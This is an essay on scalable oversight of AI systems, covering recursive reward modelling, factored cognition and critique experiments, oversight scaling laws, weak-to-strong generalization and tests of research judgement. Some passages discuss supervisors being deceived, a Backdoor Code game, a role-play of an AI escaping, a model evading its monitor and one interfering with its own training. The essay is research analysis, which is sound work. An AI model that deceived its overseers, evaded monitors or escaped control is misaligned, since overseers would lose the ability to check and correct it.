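*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) applies the same idea to grading. A reward model learns from people's ratings to score another system's work, and that system trains to raise its score. In *recursive reward modelling*, people first train helpers to do easier evaluation tasks, then use those helpers to rate harder work. For a system that writes fantasy novels, one helper might summarise the plot, another check the grammar, and a third describe how the characters develop. People could then rate a novel without reading all of it.

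The list of things to check must be complete. If nobody assesses the dialogue, for example, training may make it arbitrarily bad in exchange for small improvements elsewhere. The paper suggests having one helper propose the list and another look for omissions. It leaves open whether a helper's mistakes lead to larger ones in the system it helps to train, or whether developers can arrange the training so that small mistakes shrink.

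### Judging a long report

Suppose an AI system writes a 400-page report on 40 experiments and concludes that its successor is not scheming. Nobody has time to check it all, so a person splits the question of whether the report supports its conclusion into smaller ones.

| Sub-question | How helpers could split it further | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Did the experiments run as described? | Check the code, data and calculations of each | Very little |
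| Do they cover the situations that matter? | List possible situations and look for each in the report | Thinking of the situations |
| Could the successor have recognised the tests? | Look for clues in each test | Clues that people don't notice |
| How much does each result reveal about the successor? | Compare the model in the experiment with the successor | Experts may disagree |
| How strong are the results together? | List what each experiment assumes and compare the lists | Assumptions that nobody lists |

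The person now has five answers to weigh instead of 400 pages to read. The first question is very easy to divide among helpers, because each can rerun one experiment without knowing anything about the other 39. The last question is hard to divide, because 40 helpers could each read one experiment, correctly find nothing wrong with it, and miss an assumption that all 40 experiments share. Comparing the helpers' lists would reveal that assumption only if they had recognised it as one.

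### What happened when people tried it

*Factored cognition* is the idea that people or AI systems can do complex thinking by splitting it into small tasks that each make sense on their own. *Solving math problems by relay* describes a 2018 test of a version of this idea, which Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans ran with 103 volunteer programmers. Each volunteer worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to somebody new. Each problem would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. In 48 hours of total work, the volunteers solved 4 of the 40 problems they started. One participant recalled sometimes spending all ten minutes reading what others had tried, and making the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

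The volunteers were new to this way of working, and few problems received much attention, so the experiment doesn't show that splitting fails. The research organisation Ought (2020) came closer to testing oversight. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and supported those with quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut them. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument, and the researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed.

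Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 per cent. But the researchers chose the passing mark after seeing the data, and other marks gave accuracies as low as 55 per cent. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. In a later comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai said that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no further ones.

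The individual failures are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims sounded right, but the reviewer was glad that the film's artistic view of history had spread. Judges missed the difference, and the second expert couldn't point it out using only quotations. In another case, a paragraph made a film sound good although no single sentence in it did, so short quotations couldn't show what the paragraph implied. Much of philosophy may pose the same problem, since philosophers often judge a theory by how well all its parts fit together.

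Language models have a similar difficulty with missing context. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that models' written reasoning more accurately described how they reached their answers when they answered each sub-question separately. But the models sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the rest of the problem.

### Critics that help people judge

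A helper can criticise a proposed answer instead of splitting the question, and another can criticise the criticism. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each level is easier than the one before. One group answered school mathematics questions. A second group critiqued two of these answers, with their working, and gave their own answers. A third group also saw two of the second group's critiques, and a fourth saw two of the third group's critiques of those. Accuracy rose from 66 per cent in the first group to 83, 91 and 94 per cent in the next three.

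Much of this gain came from extra work. Reaching the last figure took the effort of about seven people, and a majority vote among seven people who answered directly would have been right 86 per cent of the time. The levels of criticism therefore added a useful gain of about 8 percentage points more than the vote.

The benefit was less consistent when people judged AI systems that outperformed them. On harder mathematics, people alone were right on 44 per cent of questions and the larger of two models on 63 per cent. People who judged the model's answers were right on 69 per cent. Their accuracy rose to 70 per cent when they also saw the model's critiques, then fell to 66 per cent when they saw its critiques of those critiques.

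When models did all the criticism, they rarely corrected a shared error. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family gave the right answer 56 per cent of the time when one of the two answers it was shown was right, but 1 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Further levels of criticism did not help. These models are old, and the researchers had selected questions that the model usually got wrong. Still, the test shows how a chain of critics can pass on an existing mistake even when it adds no new ones.

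AI assistants do well when they cite sources that people can check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked the paperwork for court rulings against people who had not responded to a lawsuit. An assistant that cited the relevant documents helped them work faster and reduced their errors on individual requirements by up to 62 per cent. The answers were in the documents, so the reviewers could check the assistant's claims.

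Judging research is less like this. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a study in which four people rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The AI system rated its own critique 8 and found no faults in it. Four people can't establish much, but we would expect their closer agreement if the shared critique had shaped all their judgements. Someone who saw only the scores might think the four had reached the same view independently.

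A person's contribution can also make the final decision worse. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) found that AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, though they gave the AI system's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. With the more capable of two models, the AI system alone would have been more accurate than the person and the AI system together. Keeping a person at every step therefore doesn't guarantee better judgement, but removing people leaves no one who might notice a fault that the AI systems share. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank debate and recursive reward modelling for AI agents in practical use, because there is so little evidence.

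### How large each step can be

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between the supervisor and the model it oversees. The researchers had language models play four games in which one model supervises and another tries to defeat it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to win 10 games for every one it loses. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on a public leaderboard.

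The table gives their estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using whichever number of steps works best.

| Game | What the supervisor must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group identify its secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

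A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so Debate's lead over the rest is less impressive than it looks. More encouragingly, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the supervisor. The stronger model tries to deceive the supervisor in these games, so the figures don't directly measure sincere error. A sincerely mistaken system wouldn't hide its faults on purpose, but it also wouldn't show signs of lying.

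Engels and colleagues also calculated when several small steps are better than one large one. In the simplest case, an extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Let *D* be the total gap in ability and *A* the supervisor's advantage, meaning how far its rating in the game exceeds that of an equally capable opponent. If a chain has *n* equal steps and all of them must succeed, its chance of success is

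$$\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(D/n-A)/400}}\right)^n.$$

For a total gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Supervisor's advantage | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | almost 0% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 9% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 78% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier for the supervisor but add more chances to fail. If the game gives the supervisor no advantage, the odds are close to even on even a tiny step, and a single large step is the least bad choice. With an advantage of 400 points, four steps are much better than one, while 20 are no better. Anyone who wants to use this method should therefore first look for tasks on which checking is much easier than deceiving.

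The calculation treats the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors grow or shrink.

### A ladder for philosophy

Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" to make AI systems good at philosophy. Philosophers would write tests of philosophical skill and grade AI systems on them, and developers would modify the systems to score higher. Once the systems were somewhat better than most philosophers, they would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. Graders would mark the quality of the reasoning rather than whether they agreed with the conclusion. A utilitarian grader, for instance, should give a high mark to a brilliant defence of Kant's ethics.

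The plan assumes that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Many people can tell that the philosopher Derek Parfit reasoned very well, though few could have written his books. Wen and colleagues' results on mathematics questions fit this assumption, but those questions had known answers. Many of Parfit's admirers reject his conclusions, so their admiration is better evidence that people can recognise skill than that they can recognise truth. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that graders at some level may no longer be able to recognise work better than their own, but would find it a bit surprising if this ability stopped abruptly.

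Grading only the reasoning stops graders from rewarding their own opinions, but it also means ignoring the conclusion, which may itself be a sign of error. Bentham's Bulldog allows an exception for conclusions as plainly wrong as a flat Earth. But some graders would consider the verdict that gardening is immoral just as plainly wrong, and the plan includes no independent way to decide whether they are right.

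Graders also need a view of what good reasoning is, including how far to trust intuitions about particular cases and how much to value a simple theory. These are philosophical questions too, so the initial graders' answers could influence every later generation, even if nobody graded the conclusions.

### Errors along the chain

Suppose the ladder has 20 links, and each has an independent probability of 0.98 of being sound, meaning that the new system judges at least as well as its graders. The probability that the whole chain is sound is

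$$0.98^{20}\approx0.67.$$

So even if each link is very reliable, the chain fails about one time in three. Developers could improve these odds by having three independent graders judge each link and following the majority. If each grader is right with probability 0.98, each link is sound with probability about 0.999, and the whole chain with probability about 0.98.

AI systems have completed much longer chains this way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a 20-disk puzzle that took more than a million moves. The researchers had a language model vote several times on each move, and the solution contained no errors. Voting worked because the model's mistakes on any one move were independent enough and every move had a right answer under fixed rules. *LEAD* (2026) also found that models needed to split long tasks to carry them out reliably.

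Other results make independence look doubtful. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models became more likely to make a mistake when they could see their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, although letting models reason before answering reduced it. People can also miss errors passed on to them. In the longest chain of the relay experiment, which had 41 players, a bug in one line of code survived to the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

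A bias in the first judge is worse than an independent failure, because every link can work perfectly and still pass it on. Suppose the chain starts with philosophers who undervalue any argument that gives moral weight to insects. The first AI systems learn this standard from them and use it to judge the next generation. A later system that pointed out the mistake would get lower marks. The figure of 0.67 doesn't include this kind of error, because it covers only the faults that new links add.

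Repeating the process can expose independent failures but not a bias that every run inherits. Suppose developers build 25 separate ladders and ask each final system the same yes-or-no question. If each system has a 67 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 96 per cent of the time. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the philosophers who started all the ladders shared a bias that leads to the wrong answer, the majority's chance of being right can't exceed 90 per cent, however many ladders there are. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting conclusions on which differently trained systems converge, but an inherited bias would make them converge too.

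### Putting the pieces back together

Even if every small judgement is sound, someone has to combine them. This is fairly simple in a debate about a deductive argument, where the conclusion follows if all the steps are true. A safety assessment requires combining linked probabilities, and Bowkis and colleagues consider how to do this an unsolved problem.

Comparing the studies two at a time may not reveal the links between their flaws. Suppose studies A and B each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being flawed, and study C is flawed exactly when A and B are both flawed or both sound. Each pair is independent, so knowing whether one study is flawed doesn't help a reader predict whether another is. Yet all three are flawed 25 per cent of the time, twice as often as if they were fully independent. With 40 studies, there are more than a trillion possible groups to check.

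The links can also change suddenly. Many studies might assume that a model can't interfere with its own training. If a new model learned to do so, all those studies would become unreliable at once, even though nobody had made a mistake in them.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check carefully. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original ones, and developers would train the first agent to make those predictions more accurate. People would then have far fewer results to combine. But the accuracy of the predictions measures how well the new studies represent the old ones, not whether either set is right. If all the original studies relied on the same false assumption, repeating it in the new ones could make the predictions more accurate.

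## Does success on checkable questions justify trust on uncheckable ones?

When people can't check an AI system's answer, even in pieces, they can still look at its record. A system that has been right about every theorem and forecast might seem trustworthy on ethics too. Carl Shulman has proposed a more careful version of this inference that would test ways of reasoning instead of individual systems. Bentham's Bulldog reports the proposal and considers it arguably the most promising plan for AI philosophy.

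### Choosing rules of reasoning by their results

Developers would first train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One system might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases and another on general principles. The systems might also differ in how much fit with the data they sacrifice for simplicity, and in how they extrapolate from what people can observe to what they can't. Developers would then compare the systems on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and trust the top scorer's answers to the unverifiable questions. They could also combine the answers of several high scorers, so that the result didn't depend on one constitution's quirks.

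Bentham's Bulldog raises the objection that the rules that work in science may be the wrong rules for philosophy. Physicists have done well by looking for simple theories that fit the data. An AI system selected for preferring simple theories might favour an ethics with one principle, such as maximising happiness, over one with a dozen separate duties that sometimes conflict. If morality really does consist of many such duties, selecting the system for success in physics will have trained it to reject the correct theory.

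Reaching the right answer may also depend on a reasoner's starting intuitions. Two systems could follow the same rules and differ only in whether an insect's suffering seems bad to them. They would get the same scores in mathematics, physics and forecasting, so we couldn't use those scores to distinguish between them, just as no observation can change the relative odds of two theories that predict the same data.

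Bentham's Bulldog replies that the training that makes a system superintelligent may also improve its starting intuitions, because many human intuitions are wrong because of biases that such a system wouldn't have. People neglect scale, for example. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A system that is good with quantities probably wouldn't make this mistake.

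The reply works for intuitions that nearly everyone would disown once they saw the problem. It helps less when philosophers disagree about which intuition is the bias, because success in physics wouldn't settle the disagreement. For example, some think it is a mistake to care more about one's own child than about a stranger's, while others count the rightness of doing so among the few things in ethics that people know for certain.

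Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if this plan can't provide assurance, it is hard to see what could. That may be true, but the best available plan could still be unreliable. People also might not follow it. A commenter on the essay predicts that a superintelligence will announce that there are no objective moral facts, and that philosophers like Bentham's Bulldog will refuse to accept this. People would have to decide which constitution to trust before they saw its conclusions, to avoid just keeping the answers they like.

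Developers could test part of the plan in advance by ranking the constitutions on their results in mathematics and physics, then checking whether the same ones rank highest in a very different subject, such as dating old manuscripts. If the ranking changed from one checkable subject to the next, developers would have little reason to expect it to hold in ethics.

### What 300 correct answers prove

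Suppose a system answers 300 test questions without a mistake. If its true error rate is *e*, the probability of such a run is

$$(1-e)^{300}.$$

For an error rate of 1 per cent this is about 0.049, so a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, *n* tests without an error put the rate below roughly 3/*n* at the same confidence. A limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 answers without an error, and a limit of 1 in a million takes three million.

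The calculation assumes that the tester drew questions at random from the same population as those people will later ask. Three hundred ordinary games of Go would have given a good estimate of how often KataGo lost ordinary games, but they would not have revealed its blind spot for rings.

An uncheckable question can't be in the sample, because a test question needs a known answer. If a developer collects 10,000 questions from real users and throws out the 500 that nobody can mark, the system's score on the remaining 9,500 will be the same whether it would have got all 500 right or all 500 wrong.

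Anyone who trusts the system on the 500 is therefore relying on a belief that its skill carries over. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of this, in which case the system will be right 99 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions in ethics. Otherwise it will do no better than a coin. The probability that a given answer is right is then

$$0.6\times0.99+0.4\times0.5\approx0.79.$$

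If the system answers another 300,000 checkable questions correctly, the figure rises only to 0.80. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the skill carries over to uncheckable questions, and answering more checkable ones doesn't reduce that doubt.

People sometimes have good reason to trust a method beyond the range where they have tested it. An engineer can be confident about a new bridge because well-tested theories explain how steel and concrete behave under load. A theory of how an AI system reasons could justify similar trust if it showed that the system uses the same sound procedure for checkable and uncheckable questions. But as Wei Dai complained, nobody yet has a good explicit account of what makes philosophical reasoning sound.

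### Strong pupils with weak teachers

Some of the first experiments on whether skill carries over came from OpenAI in 2023, when Collin Burns and colleagues published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. People who supervise a superhuman system will be weaker than the system, so the researchers used a weak model as a stand-in for people. They had a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, answer questions, and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those answers, mistakes included. GPT-4 might simply have learned to repeat the mistakes. To measure how far it did better, they calculated the *performance gap recovered*:

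$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{pupil taught by the weak model}-\text{weak model}}{\text{pupil taught with correct answers}-\text{weak model}}.$$

If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, a strong model trained on its answers 70 per cent, and a strong model trained on correct answers 80 per cent, then training on the weak model's answers has recovered half the gap between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-4, as the strong model, typically recovered about half the gap on a range of language tasks, and nearly 80 per cent of it when the training encouraged confident disagreement with the weak model. It recovered only about 10 per cent when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

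The pupil could outdo its teacher because it had already acquired most of the relevant knowledge from its original training on human writing. The teacher's answers mainly showed it which task to do. Burns and colleagues warned that this might make the method look better than it is, since a future system's superhuman knowledge would not come from human writing and could be harder to bring out. They also expected stronger models to be better at imitating human errors. Scattered mistakes are hard to imitate, but a capable pupil could learn a consistent one exactly, such as always undervaluing insects.

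Later work removed some of the supervision. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had a model label questions itself, looking for labels that were consistent and helped to predict one another. On several standard tests, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones. The method failed on categories the model had no reason to regard as natural, such as an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. If human writing doesn't make moral truth a natural category, the method would probably miss that too.

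In 2026 Anthropic put AI agents to work on the problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen and others, reports that the agents found ways to recover 97 per cent of the gap on one task, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who spent a week on it. The best method worked less well on programming and brought no clear gain when the team tried it on one of Anthropic's production models.

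All these experiments needed the correct answers to calculate a score. The results are encouraging for cases where the pupil already has knowledge that its teacher lacks, but if both lack it, the pupil has nothing to recover.

### Proving theorems and judging proposals

AI results from 2026 let us compare a subject where people can check the answers with one where they mostly can't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with known answers. Models have also settled famous open questions with machine-checked proofs.

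*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, including one to measure whether a model that works inside a monitoring system learns things that help it evade the monitor. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the better proposal at least two points higher.

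The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60 per cent of the time. The others did not clearly do better than a coin flip. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the researcher's favourite 77 per cent of the time.

These scores could mean that the models judge research badly. They could also reflect the small sample, or experts who are wrong themselves.

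Luck could explain most of the differences between the models. If 19 people tossed coins to choose between the proposals in 92 pairs, the luckiest would on average be right about 60 per cent of the time and the unluckiest about 40 per cent. The models ranged from 41 to 60 per cent. The pairs also reuse the same 50 proposals, some of them ten times, so the test provides less information than 92 pairs of different proposals would.

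Still, Fable 5 probably wasn't guessing at random. Its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent as it reasoned for longer, and it was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. In the other 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of these right. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to, and hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. So part of the shortfall looks like a systematic error with a known cause, though 18 pairs is a very small sample.

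The experts' judgements are an uncertain standard. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53 per cent of the time when their judgements were not selected for confidence. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and traced 17 per cent of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, which rereading can fix. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about things like how widely a technique would work, and 21 per cent from different views of how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility. Discussion may resolve the last two kinds of disagreement without leading the researchers to the right answer.

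A little arithmetic shows how much the experts' errors could explain. Suppose each expert picks the truly better proposal with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.77,$$

which makes *a* about 0.87. A perfect judge would then match the experts on only 87 per cent of pairs, and a model that matched them on 60 per cent would really be right on about 64 per cent. Independent errors therefore account for little of the gap. Shared errors could account for all of it. If most safety researchers overrate a fashionable kind of experiment, they will agree with each other about it, and a model with better judgement will lose marks every time. The only way to find out would be to carry out both projects in each pair, and even then people would have to judge which had taught them more.

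Commenters on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also questioned the human comparison. The researchers could talk to each other and change their minds, while each model worked alone. One commenter estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion. A team member conceded that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

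The test therefore gives no evidence that models judge safety proposals at an expert level, let alone a superhuman one. It is too small, and its standard too uncertain, to show how bad their judgement is.

Models do much better at research decisions that experiments can check. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Baig and colleagues tested older models on different tasks, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of having checkable answers. But we would expect this contrast if models improve fastest where developers can measure success.

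In a comment on *TASTE*, the team member similarly predicts that developers will by default train models to make good decisions in research with measurable results. The team member says it is uncertain how well that skill will transfer to research without measurable results. If training on one hard-to-verify test improved performance on others, the team member adds, models would probably be much stronger already.

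Models with high scores don't always do ordinary office work well either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

### Tests that hide the answer

Researchers can't measure accuracy on uncheckable questions, but they can pretend that a checkable question is uncheckable. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested testing oversight methods on tasks where a model knows more than ordinary people and less than experts. The ordinary people supervise the model without the experts' help, and the experts mark the result at the end. Researchers call this *sandwiching*, and most of the debate experiments work in a similar way.

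The same idea could test Shulman's plan. Developers would choose a constitution by its results in mathematics and physics, then ask the winning system to diagnose patients from past cases in which an autopsy later revealed the illness. They would have to keep the autopsy results sealed until the end. If they looked at the score, adjusted the system and tried again 20 times, they would be training it on the answers, which they can't do in ethics.

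One encouraging result comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), in which Peter Hase and colleagues trained models on easy questions, such as school science, and tested them on hard ones from the same field. The models gained 70 to 100 per cent of the improvement that training on the hard questions would have brought. However, this may not extend to questions such as the moral status of insects, which differ from school physics much more than university physics does.

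Another way to hide the answer is to train a model only on texts written before anyone knew it. Researchers could ask a model trained only on texts from before 1887 whether light needs an aether to travel through, then compare its answer with what physicists learned later. The main difficulty is keeping later knowledge out. To check whether a model has already seen the papers in a test, a commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* suggests giving it only a paper's title and authors and asking it to recall as much as it can. Giving the same task to a model that finished training before the paper existed would show how much can be guessed. For the aether test, there may be too few old texts to train a model as capable as today's.

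*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a shorter interval. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions that people took, but fell well short on specific approaches. However, the comparison rewards a model for anticipating what researchers did, so a brilliant idea that nobody pursued would score badly. An earlier test, *TastyBench* (2025), found models poor at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, but its creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

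Historical tests are harder to interpret in ethics. Suppose a model that had read only eighteenth-century books concluded that slavery was wrong, although many of those books defended it. This would suggest that reasoning can overcome errors in the training material. But abolitionists were also writing at the time, so the model might just have sided with them. Researchers would also be grading the model by present-day moral opinion, so they would fail a model that reached a truth people still reject.

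These tests can use only questions whose answers people eventually recognised, and such questions may be easier than the rest. The number of subjects also limits what the tests can show, however many questions each subject contains. Suppose developers picked ten unrelated subjects at random and found that a system's skill carried over to all of them. They could be 95 per cent confident only that it fails to carry over to fewer than about 26 per cent of subjects like those. Ethics might be too different from those subjects for this estimate to apply.
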